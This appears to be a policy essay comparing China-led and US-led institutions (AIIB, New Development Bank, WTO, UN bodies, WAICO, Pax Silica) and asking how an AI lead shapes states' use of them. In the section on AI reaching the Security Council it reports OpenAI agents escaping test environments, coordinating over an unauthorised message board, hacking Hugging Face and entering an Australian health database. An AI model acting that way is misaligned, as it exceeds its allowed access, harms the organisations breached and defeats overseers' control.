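*The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (2023), also by Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, estimates that the AIIB's founders started fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects than they would have if the AIIB had not existed. The estimate is based on other countries' borrowing.

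Countries that founded the AIIB may already have been turning away from the World Bank, in which case the new bank would have been a result of that shift, not its cause. The study's *Supporting Information* (2022) includes a placebo test to address this. It also suggests that the founders caused the fall in their World Bank infrastructure projects, and that the World Bank was not punishing them by offering less. The result covers only the number of infrastructure projects, so it does not show that founders borrowed less from the World Bank overall, and none of them left it.

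The World Bank may have responded without changing its voting shares. Qian and colleagues' *Strategic Evaluations* (2025) considers whether it tried to keep the founders' business by rating their completed projects more favorably. Rewarding members who threaten to go elsewhere encourages others to make the same threat. Generous ratings would benefit borrowers and attract little notice, so they would be a convenient concession but hard to prove.

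### The BRICS bank and its reserve pool

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, known as BRICS, signed the treaty for the New Development Bank in July 2014, and the bank opened in Shanghai a year later with an Indian president. Each of the five subscribed $10 billion and received a fifth of the votes, although China's economy is larger than those of the other four combined. India reportedly insisted on equal shares, and China accepted them in return for hosting the bank.

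No founder has a veto. The most important decisions need the support of four of the five founders and two-thirds of all votes. New members dilute the founders' voting power only a little, because the founders must together keep at least 55 percent of the votes and no other member can have more than 7 percent.

By mid-2025 the New Development Bank had approved $40 billion for 122 projects and paid out $22.4 billion, according to BRICS Brasil's *New Development Bank consolidates strategic expansion*. It approved about $3.2 billion in 2025, less than a third of the AIIB's total. Eight of the projects it approved that year, more than 40 percent, were joint ventures with other development banks, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

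The five also agreed in 2014 on a $100 billion reserve pool, the Contingent Reserve Arrangement. China pledged $41 billion, Brazil, India and Russia $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. Members divide 5 percent of the votes equally and the rest in proportion to their pledges, which gives China about 40 percent (1 + 0.95 × 41).

| | Chiang Mai pool | BRICS pool |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $240 billion | $100 billion |
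| China's share of votes | 28.4% | about 40% |
| Share of a member's limit available without an IMF program | 40% | 30% |
| Known loans | None | None |

South Africa is the member most likely to need the BRICS pool. It can borrow up to $10 billion, twice its pledge, but only $3 billion without an IMF program. During the pandemic in 2020, it borrowed $4.3 billion from the IMF and $1 billion from the New Development Bank but did not draw on the pool. IMF emergency loans carried few conditions that year, so the pool offered South Africa little that it could not get on similar terms elsewhere.

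### What BRICS expansion has added by 2026

Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined BRICS in 2024, and Indonesia joined in 2025. Joining BRICS does not make a country a member of its New Development Bank, and Bangladesh and Algeria belong to the bank but not to BRICS. In March 2026 each of the bank's five founders had its own director, while Bangladesh, the Emirates, Egypt and Algeria shared one (New Development Bank, *Minutes of the Fiftieth Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2026). The bank later welcomed Uzbekistan as a member (New Development Bank, *NDB Board of Directors Convened Its 51st Meeting in Shanghai*), but newcomers on this scale add little capital.

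BRICS expansion may have mattered more inside the IMF. The original five members hold about 14.2 percent of its votes, just short of a blocking share. The five newer members add about 2.7 points, so all ten voting together would have a blocking share of about 16.9 percent.

Voting together is a lot to ask of BRICS members. China and India have an unsettled border, and Iran and the United Arab Emirates dispute three islands in the Gulf, though BRICS finance ministers agreed on a common position on IMF quotas in 2025. A blocking share would only let BRICS prevent changes, and it wants changes. But it could withhold consent to something the United States wants until it gets more votes in return.

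### How close this comes to a rival order

Borrowers can now seek funding for a railway or power line from either the World Bank or the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which is one sign of a rival order. They do not have to choose between the two, because most belong to both and the banks often finance the same project. India, China's main rival in Asia, is the AIIB's second-largest shareholder and biggest borrower.

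Russia's experience is stronger evidence against separate camps. In March 2022, within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, both the AIIB and the New Development Bank stopped new business in Russia. Russia was the AIIB's third-largest shareholder and a founder of the New Development Bank, where it had as many votes as China. Both banks raise money by selling bonds to international investors and needed to protect their credit ratings, so Western sanctions limited them even though the United States had no vote in either.

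China departs further from the older lenders' rules when it lends alone. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's state lenders have used confidentiality clauses and collateral held in offshore accounts to get ahead of other creditors, and have blocked some debt restructurings. China's central bank also provides swap lines directly, and some countries have used them. Even these can support the IMF, since Argentina used Chinese currency in 2023 to repay part of its IMF debt.

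American policy could widen the division. According to IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*, Washington demanded in 2025 that the World Bank retreat from subjects such as climate change, while China welcomed the AIIB's members to Beijing that June. The AIIB says that 71 percent of its regular financing in 2025 went to projects with climate benefits. If the World Bank withdrew from climate work, borrowers would have a reason to move to the AIIB unrelated to votes.

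The new banks grew because their founders had spare money and borrowers could use it as easily as any other lender's. The reserve pools had money too, but borrowers preferred other sources of help. China's new AI organisation will also depend on having spare resources that other countries want to use, and China has less to spare in AI than in finance. It can share models fairly cheaply, but with about a tenth of the world's compute it has few chips to offer.

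## Does a dominant state keep using institutions as its lead grows?

The United States has chips to spare, unlike China, and its share of the world's compute is still growing. In most of the cases so far, a challenger was catching up and wanted more votes. A state with a growing lead already has the votes and vetoes it won when the institutions were founded, and it can keep using them or decide it no longer needs to.

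### Restraint as an investment

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studies what the leading states did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has gained power through victory can dominate others, withdraw, or try to build an order that others will accept. To build such an order, it must convince weaker states that it will neither exploit nor abandon them, so it accepts rules that limit its own freedom. The weaker states accept the rules in return, and the leader hopes the rules will still protect its position after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry says that such rules "limit the returns to power". He means that a state that is temporarily ahead cannot make its advantage permanent, so weaker states can risk staying in the order.

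An example with invented numbers shows when a leading state benefits from restraint. The state gains 100 a year if it uses its power freely and 80 if it keeps to common rules. After it loses its lead, it gains 60 a year if those rules exist and 40 if they don't. Suppose it plans 30 years ahead. If its lead lasts 10 years, restraint means giving up 200 during the lead and gaining 400 afterward. If its lead lasts 20 years, it gives up 400 and gains 200. The loss and gain are equal if the lead lasts 15 years. In this example, a state that expects to lead permanently has no reason to accept any rules.

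Ikenberry expects a wider gap in power to make such bargains more likely, because the strong state can give up more in the short term and weaker states are more eager for protection. The example gives the same result only if the leader expects its lead to fade. American leaders after 1945 could reasonably expect that, since Europe and Japan were going to rebuild. A government that believed Davidson's model, in which an early lead in AI helps the leader extend it, might not expect its lead to fade.

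Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials. A general security guarantee proposed in 1815 failed partly because the governments involved could not make binding promises, as the eccentric personal diplomacy of the Russian tsar, Alexander, showed most clearly.

### What the United States gave and kept in 1945

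Estimates of the US share of world output at the end of the Second World War range from about a third to a half. The economic historian Angus Maddison, using purchasing-power parity, estimated it at about 27 percent in 1950, after other economies had partly recovered.

At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which founded the IMF and the World Bank, the United States was assigned $2.75 billion of the IMF's $8.8 billion in quotas. Each of the 44 countries received 250 basic votes plus one for every $100,000 of quota, which gave the United States 27,750 of 99,000 votes, or 28 percent. The Soviet Union signed the agreement but never joined, which raised the US share to about 32 percent. China was due 5.8 percent of the votes, about the same share it has now.

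Changes to IMF quotas needed 80 percent of the votes, so the United States had a veto from the start. The IMF and the World Bank both set up their headquarters in Washington. American negotiators rejected the British economist John Maynard Keynes's plan for a larger fund, under which debtor countries could have run up overdrafts of about $26 billion, mostly at American expense. They conceded a rule that let other members restrict purchases of American goods if dollars ran short, but the IMF never invoked it.

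The United States had one of 51 votes in the UN General Assembly but paid about 40 percent of the budget. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State who led planning for the UN, wrote in his memoirs that his government would not have stayed a day without its veto in the Security Council.

American restraint was therefore real but limited. Other states gained a regular hearing, access to loans, and the ability to outvote the United States on secondary matters, but they could not force it to do anything important. Restraint did help preserve American influence in the way Ikenberry describes. The US share of world output has fallen to about a quarter at market exchange rates, yet the United States still has its vetoes and picks the World Bank's president. The Cold War makes this evidence hard to interpret because, as Ikenberry acknowledges, fear of the Soviet Union gave the allies their own reason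 to stay close.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power of states, think the rules themselves did much less. In Gilpin's account, an order reflects the distribution of power, and the strongest state keeps the rules as long as they serve its interests. A good deal of evidence supports this view.

- In 1948 more than 50 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization with one vote per member. The United States had proposed the body, but President Harry Truman's government gave up asking Congress to approve it in 1950.
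- Under the post-war monetary rules, foreign governments could exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 they held far more dollars than the United States had gold to cover, and President Nixon ended the exchange without consulting the IMF.
- In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

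Ikenberry can answer that the IMF survived 1971 and that its members wrote new rules. He has better evidence from the end of the Cold War, when the United States led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries. Many realists expected its allies to drift away or combine against it, but the allies did neither. The United States also took on new obligations by joining the WTO in 1995, where judges could rule against it without its consent.

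### How one member emptied the WTO's appeals court

A government that thinks another has broken trade rules can ask the WTO for a panel of experts to decide the case, and the loser can appeal. Until 2019 appeals went to the Appellate Body, seven judges who served four-year terms and heard cases in threes. Members adopted its rulings unless all of them, including the winner, objected. But appointing a judge required consensus, so any member could block it.

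The United States began blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2016, when the Obama administration refused one judge a second term. The Trump administration blocked every appointment, and the Biden administration did the same. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal, and since late 2020 there have been none.

WTO panels still issue reports, but a government that loses can block the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. WTO remedies apply only to the future, and members can authorise them only after any appeal has finished. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counts 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022, of which governments appealed 18 "into the void." The defending side filed 17 of those appeals, and the United States filed eight of the 18. New complaints fell to about seven a year, from an average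 of 24 over the previous 25 years. Some of that drop may have other causes, but governments have less reason to bring a case that the other side can block.

The United States objects that the WTO's appeal judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. At a meeting on November 24, 2026, its officials cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). They also objected that appeals overran their 90-day limit and that judges reviewed facts as well as law. Other members took some of these complaints seriously, and in 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles that would have tightened the rules on deadlines, precedent and facts. The United States judged them insufficient. Colombia, speaking for 132 members, has now asked 102 times for the appointment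 of new judges to begin.

The timing fits poorly with any theory in which a growing lead makes institutions unnecessary. The United States accepted the WTO's appeals court when the American lead was near its widest, and disabled it after China's economy had been catching up for two decades. American officials thought that WTO rules dealt badly with Chinese subsidies and restrained the American response to them. The United States seems to have been escaping rules that had become a greater burden, rather than discarding rules it no longer needed, which fits Gilpin's theory better than Ikenberry's.

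### A substitute court for some members

In April 2020 nineteen members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise to send appeals between them to arbitration while the Appellate Body cannot work. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each case, decide only the legal questions needed to settle it, and aim to finish in 90 days. Pahis notes that these limits respond to several American criticisms.

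Ministers from 34 participants in the arrangement issued a joint statement, the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), in March. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports 61 members, counting the EU's 27 countries separately, with roughly 60 percent of world trade. China, Japan, Britain and Brazil are members, but the United States and India are not. The 60 percent figure overstates the arrangement's reach, because the arrangement covers only disputes between members. If members traded with everyone in proportion to size, only about 36 percent of world trade (0.6 × 0.6) would be between two members, and much of that is inside the EU, which has its own courts.

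The United States is not persuaded. The US Trade Representative's *Statements by the United States* (2025) points out that a member of the arrangement had itself criticised a recent award, on Chinese patent disputes, for inventing obligations. That is a fair point about one award, but it is harder to reconcile with American practice. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling against its clean-energy tax credits to the Appellate Body, which it keeps empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

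In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States could refuse the first request, but a second one succeeds unless every member objects. If Brazil wins, the United States could then appeal to a court that has no judges, leaving the case unresolved. Some governments have prepared for such appeals. The EU changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate if it wins a panel ruling and the loser appeals in this way.

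### Where WTO reform stands

WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but did not agree on a reform declaration or a work plan. They also failed to bring into the WTO an investment agreement that 129 members had approved, because that too needs consensus, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute. Sixty-six members decided to proceed with an electronic commerce agreement among themselves. When the WTO's head accepted the deposit of that agreement, the United States criticised her and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

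Talks continue in Geneva on decision-making, development, fair competition and the trading system's basic purposes. The WTO (2026) described the October round as more substantive than earlier ones, though members still disagreed on whether to reopen existing rules. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a chronology by the trade writers Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, gives a less hopeful account. It finds that members have failed to narrow their differences since 2022, with limited agreement only on helping poorer countries use the dispute system.

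American aims have also moved beyond the court. In its December 2025 paper *On WTO Reform*, the United States put the most-favored-nation principle on the agenda. This rule, which extends a tariff cut for one member to all of them, has underpinned the trading system since 1947. In March the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the WTO would play a limited role and that Washington would work through regional, bilateral and, where necessary, unilateral channels. By then the United States had fallen behind on its dues, and the WTO planned to cut its 2026 spending from 204.9 to 183.4 million Swiss francs, according to The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (2026). The United States now largely bypasses the WTO, though most other members still use its rules with one another.

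### Sixty-six withdrawals

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement when he returned to office in January 2025, and left the UN Human Rights Council within weeks. The United States also announced its third departure from UNESCO.

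On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered departments to withdraw from 66 more bodies, after a review of every international organisation the US belonged to. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. About 17 deal with climate, energy or the environment, including the UN climate convention and the scientific panel that advises it. The list also includes UN Women, the Population Fund, the Peacebuilding Commission and bodies as small as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" means ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, since a member state cannot resign from a UN department.

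The official reason is that membership is contrary to American interests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained more specifically of "gender equity" campaigns and "climate orthodoxy" and said that the organisations "actively seek to constrain American sovereignty" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Nobody involved cited a lead in AI, and the United States also left UNESCO in 1984, long before it had such a lead.

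The pattern of exits follows the American say in each body fairly closely.

| Body | Formal voice of the United States | What it did in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Permanent seat and veto | Stayed, and won approval for its Gaza plan |
| IMF | 16.5% of votes, a blocking share | Stayed, and backed a quota increase |
| World Bank | 15.9% of votes, and by custom the presidency | Stayed, and pressed it to narrow its work |
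| WTO | Can block any consensus | Stayed, blocked judges and fell into arrears |
| WHO | One vote among more than 190 | Left |
| UNESCO | One vote among more than 190 | Gave notice to leave |

The United States does not leave an institution merely because members have equal votes. It has stayed in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), where it has one vote in the assembly, because American airlines need common rules to fly abroad. A dominant state seems to keep the institutions that it controls or cannot do without, roughly as realists would expect.

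### What happened to the budgets

Unpaid dues hurt the UN more than the exits did. The United States owed it more than $4 billion in February 2026 and paid about $160 million, according to The Citizen's *US pays $160 million of more than $4 billion owed to UN* (2026). In August a document sent to Congress outlined a plan to pay $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. China also still owed about $430 million for the year in early July, when only 119 of the 193 members had paid, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026).

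An old UN budget rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the UN has a budget of 100, collects 80 and spends 80. The rule treated the other 20 as savings and credited it to the members, including those that had not paid, so the UN collected 20 less the next time. In June 2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for four years. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the UN would otherwise have had to return $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027.

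The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than the year before, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on January 1. Members also cut the peacekeeping budget by 10 percent, to $5.1 billion, according to *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed cutting a further 1.2 percent for 2027 and warned that efficiency gains will not solve the cash problem, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

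The WHO has kept operating without its largest contributor, the United States. Its members approved a 2026–2027 budget about a fifth smaller than planned, but they also raised their compulsory dues by 20 percent. In May 2025 they adopted a pandemic preparedness treaty without U.S. participation. Ikenberry's theory partly predicts this, because it holds that institutions become harder to abandon as more governments build their work around them. But it also predicts that the leading state will stay, which the United States did not do.

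### What an AI leader would still need from others

An AI lead would give the United States more reason to act alone if it reduced the country's dependence on others. Its lead has not done so yet, although it has most of the world's compute. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, which cost little compared with the chips they go into. The United States had to bargain, and three weeks later the two presidents agreed a truce. China suspended its controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its own export controls to subsidiaries of restricted companies.

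Chips and minerals are the dependencies a leader could most plausibly escape. AI systems might design new chipmaking tools or find substitutes for rare earths, but someone would still have to build the mines, refineries and factories. Until those were running, Taiwan, the Netherlands and China could each do serious damage by withholding supplies. Suppliers can ask for the most in the early years of a lead, when the leader is expanding fastest and needs them most.

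Market access is a weaker source of leverage, both for the leading state and for other countries. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, observes that the United States has a smaller share of world trade than many Americans believe. When it raised tariffs in 2025, other countries mostly did not copy it and signed more trade agreements with one another. American AI companies do need foreign customers to pay for their data centers, but they would need them less if AI systems and robots built more of themselves. Foreign data could also lose value once a leader had enough robots and laboratories to produce its own, though records of how foreign hospitals and factories work would be harder to replace.

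Of a dominant state's needs, the consent of other states is the least likely to disappear as its lead grows. It may want them to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists, let inspectors into their data centers, refrain from attacking its own, or host its military bases. Having more chips doesn't directly secure any of this. The dominant state could try to compel the others, but that takes substantial resources and works badly when a state can resist simply by ignoring a problem such as smuggling. This is a judgment about an economy that does not exist yet, and a lead large enough to give one state overwhelming military power could change it.

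### Could the leader bind itself?

A state that still needs others has a reason to offer them rules, but they must believe it will keep its word. Kahler thinks that belief has become harder to sustain because leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have concentrated foreign policy in small circles of loyalists. With fewer officials able to restrain the leader, policy becomes more volatile and promises less credible. That weakens the advantage Ikenberry attributed to democracies and makes the comparison with Tsar Alexander seem closer.

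American law can both strengthen and weaken the country's commitment to international institutions. After the paper on WTO reform appeared, a senator complained in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) that the administration had not consulted Congress. The senator argued that the paper did not change the American position, because Congress had written the most-favored-nation principle into law. Foreign governments could find this reassuring, or conclude that the American position was unclear. Congress can also delay a commitment that a president wants to keep, as it did with the 2010 IMF reform. A single memorandum was enough to order 66 withdrawals.

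A dominant state's promises are harder to trust when its lead grows quickly. Suppose a leader promises its allies benefits worth 20 a year once its AI economy is running, and the allies could cost it 30 a year by cutting off supplies. It will keep the promise because breaking it would cost more. If in five years it has replaced most of those supplies, and the allies could cost it only 5, it would keep the promise only out of goodwill. Allies who foresee this will want payment while they still have leverage, in a form the leader cannot easily take back.

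Votes are a weak concession for that purpose, since a leader can ignore an institution that outvotes it. Data centers on allied territory, under allied law, would be better, though the leader could still withhold replacement chips and new models. Handing over that much computing power would be a larger concession than any the United States made in 1945, when it kept a veto over the decisions it cared about most.

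## Who has a say over AI now, and in which bodies?

No institution yet allocates votes by compute or any other measure of AI strength. Governments discuss AI at the UN, where every state counts equally, and in a growing number of clubs and partnerships, most only a few years old. The United States, with about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, now opposes much of the UN's work on AI. China, with about 10 percent, supports that work and has also founded its own organisation.

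### The UN's scientific panel

UN members began their work on AI in agreement. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills, both without a vote. That September, members promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set up both, again without a vote, and confined them to non-military AI.

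The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. The Secretary-General chooses them from an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They publish a yearly report on the evidence and shorter briefs on particular topics, but they may not tell governments what to do.

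The agreement broke down over the appointments. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China voted in favor, as did many American allies. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate, but the United States could not block the list because no state has a veto in the Assembly.

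The list included two Americans and two Chinese, so each country has 5 percent of the seats. The US share of seats is 67 percentage points below its share of compute. This gap would matter a great deal if the panel made decisions, but it only assesses evidence. A bigger problem is that American companies own much of the evidence about the most capable models, and the panel cannot require them to share it.

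The panel published its preliminary report (2026) in July, less than five months after the vote. Its members tried to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and they say AI could bring enormous benefits if countries introduce it thoughtfully.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva days later, and the next is due in New York in 2027. It is open to all governments and to companies, researchers and campaigners. Participants do not vote or negotiate rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. The closest precedent is the Internet Governance Forum, which is also only for discussion.

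Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that neither body can lead to binding law and that UN members are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. That is fair, though the dialogue's defenders could reply that members would not have agreed by consensus to create it if it had a mandate to negotiate.

### AI reaches the Security Council

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's yearly debate of leaders and ministers in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A few days before the debate, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats.

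The scientific panel helped set the agenda. Just as the session opened, it published a brief on a group of AI agents built by OpenAI that had escaped their testing environments in July. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On September 23 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

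On the same day, the Security Council held its first meeting focused on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. It had held meetings on AI since 2023. France called this one while it held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. France has a very small share of the world's compute, so its influence here came entirely from its seat on the Council.

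The two leading AI powers took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," much as he had told the Security Council a year earlier. The United States can veto any resolution, so the Council cannot impose rules on AI while Washington holds this view. It can still discuss the subject and embarrass governments whose companies lose control of their AI systems.

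### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country had publicly announced that it would join until July 16, 2026, when 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

As Magliveras describes the agreement, WAICO has a Council of all members and a Secretariat in Shanghai. It deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include training, matching countries that need AI services with suppliers, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating members' strategies and technical standards. Any state can apply without meeting any criteria, and the Council decides on applications. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

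The Council needs two-thirds of its members to be present and tries to decide by consensus. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The table shows the fewest votes that would be enough if only the required minimum attended and nobody abstained.

| WAICO members | Members who must attend | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

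The rule lets 18 of 38 members take a decision against China's wishes, whereas China has a veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then be enough to take a decision, if only two members attended and one abstained.

Members will pay yearly dues on a scale derived from that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which places countries in ten classes with an extra one for the least developed. The Council will set the amounts and may also consider each country's level of development. WAICO can earn money from joint projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals if the Council agrees and the gifts do not distort its purposes.

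WAICO members do not get more votes by paying more. China probably does not need extra votes to lead the organisation, because it provides the headquarters and much of the expertise that members want. It also made the first concrete offer when Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, China Economic Review, 2026). If every place went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 135 on average, or 27 a year. That could help a small ministry but would hardly change a country's capabilities.

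In November 2026, China became the first signatory to approve the WAICO agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO then needed two more ratifications to legally exist.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The signatories on July 16 included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya and Serbia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories.

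SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists WAICO's first 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 that it counts as Asian, including Russia, 13 African, five Latin American and Caribbean, and three European. It cites a Chinese estimate that these countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their combined population is closer to 40 percent of the world's, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

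No major American ally was among WAICO's founders, according to Developing Telecoms. Several did join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which offered them contracts and a share in a large fund. WAICO offers training and access to models, which rich countries can mostly get without joining.

The BRICS members India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 37 that joined. India's absence is the most striking because it was preparing to host that year's BRICS summit. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and its other partnerships, and warns that this could leave it isolated when others write the rules.

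UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of WAICO's founding agreement, which gave the new body some legitimacy but no legal connection to the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The agreement commits WAICO to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. Magliveras asks whether the UN could refuse to hear WAICO in its own dialogue if WAICO produced detailed rules first. A group of 38 states that arrived with an agreed text would have an advantage over governments without one, but would be far short of a majority in the General Assembly.

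### What Washington offers

The United States has focused on controlling and selling the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, China and other rivals could buy none, and all other countries faced limits. A country in the middle group, such as India, Poland or Switzerland, could normally import about 50,000 advanced chips over three years. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, before its main provisions took effect. None of the roughly 120 countries in the middle group had a vote on the limits or their removal.

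That July President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American packages of chips, data centers, models and applications. The United States also signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea. The agreements are statements of intent that either side can drop, and the United States suspended the British one in December 2025 during a wider trade dispute.

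The most ambitious arrangement is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration, and the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands, home of the chipmaking-equipment company ASML, attended the launch but did not sign there. The declaration has no voting rules and imposes no obligations. Its value to members is better access to American technology and investment, which Washington can grant or refuse.

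This arrangement suits a state with a growing lead because the state gets cooperation from the suppliers it needs without giving them a vote. But the suppliers keep some leverage, because Pax Silica does not bind them either.

The G7 has a longer record on AI but has also avoided binding rules. In October 2023, under Japan's presidency, it published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code asks them to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. In 2025 the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. G7 leaders that year focused on getting businesses and governments to adopt AI.

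### Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no provision for inspections, but it committed the two states whose choices matter most.

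By the time of the General Assembly in September 2026, they had also reached a deal on AI incidents, which the NYU Center on International Cooperation calls narrow. Rivals who disagree about most things can still agree on how to handle accidents, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and it lasted through the rest of the Cold War.

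Bilateral deals leave out everyone else. Australia learned that an American company's agent had entered one of its databases, but it has no part in a deal between the United States and China. Wider participation would slow negotiation, and an agreement between those two countries, which have more than four-fifths of the world's compute, would cover most of the risk. Excluded states can reasonably accept such a deal as a start, though they cannot make the two powers extend it.

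### What middle powers have tried

European governments and their partners have produced the first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Canada, Japan, Israel and, under President Biden, the United States also signed the treaty. Ratification has been slow. The Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists the EU's ratification on May 15, 2026, but gives no date for the treaty's entry into force.

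The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count toward those three. The convention also exempts national security and lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. Since companies build nearly all advanced AI, a government could comply without changing much.

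Middle powers have had more success in bringing governments together than in getting them to make commitments. France hosted a summit in February 2025 at which about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later India hosted another summit, and nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its declaration. The Indian text stressed access to AI and its benefits, which almost everyone can support, and left compliance voluntary.

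The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted a separate series of meetings on military AI, and support from the great powers has fallen with each one.

| Meeting | Countries that endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 present | No | No |

In November 2024, the EU and nine countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Kenya) formed a network of government institutes that test AI models. The members run tests together and compare methods, which gives smaller countries some expertise that they would struggle to build alone. The institutes still depend on companies for access to the models.

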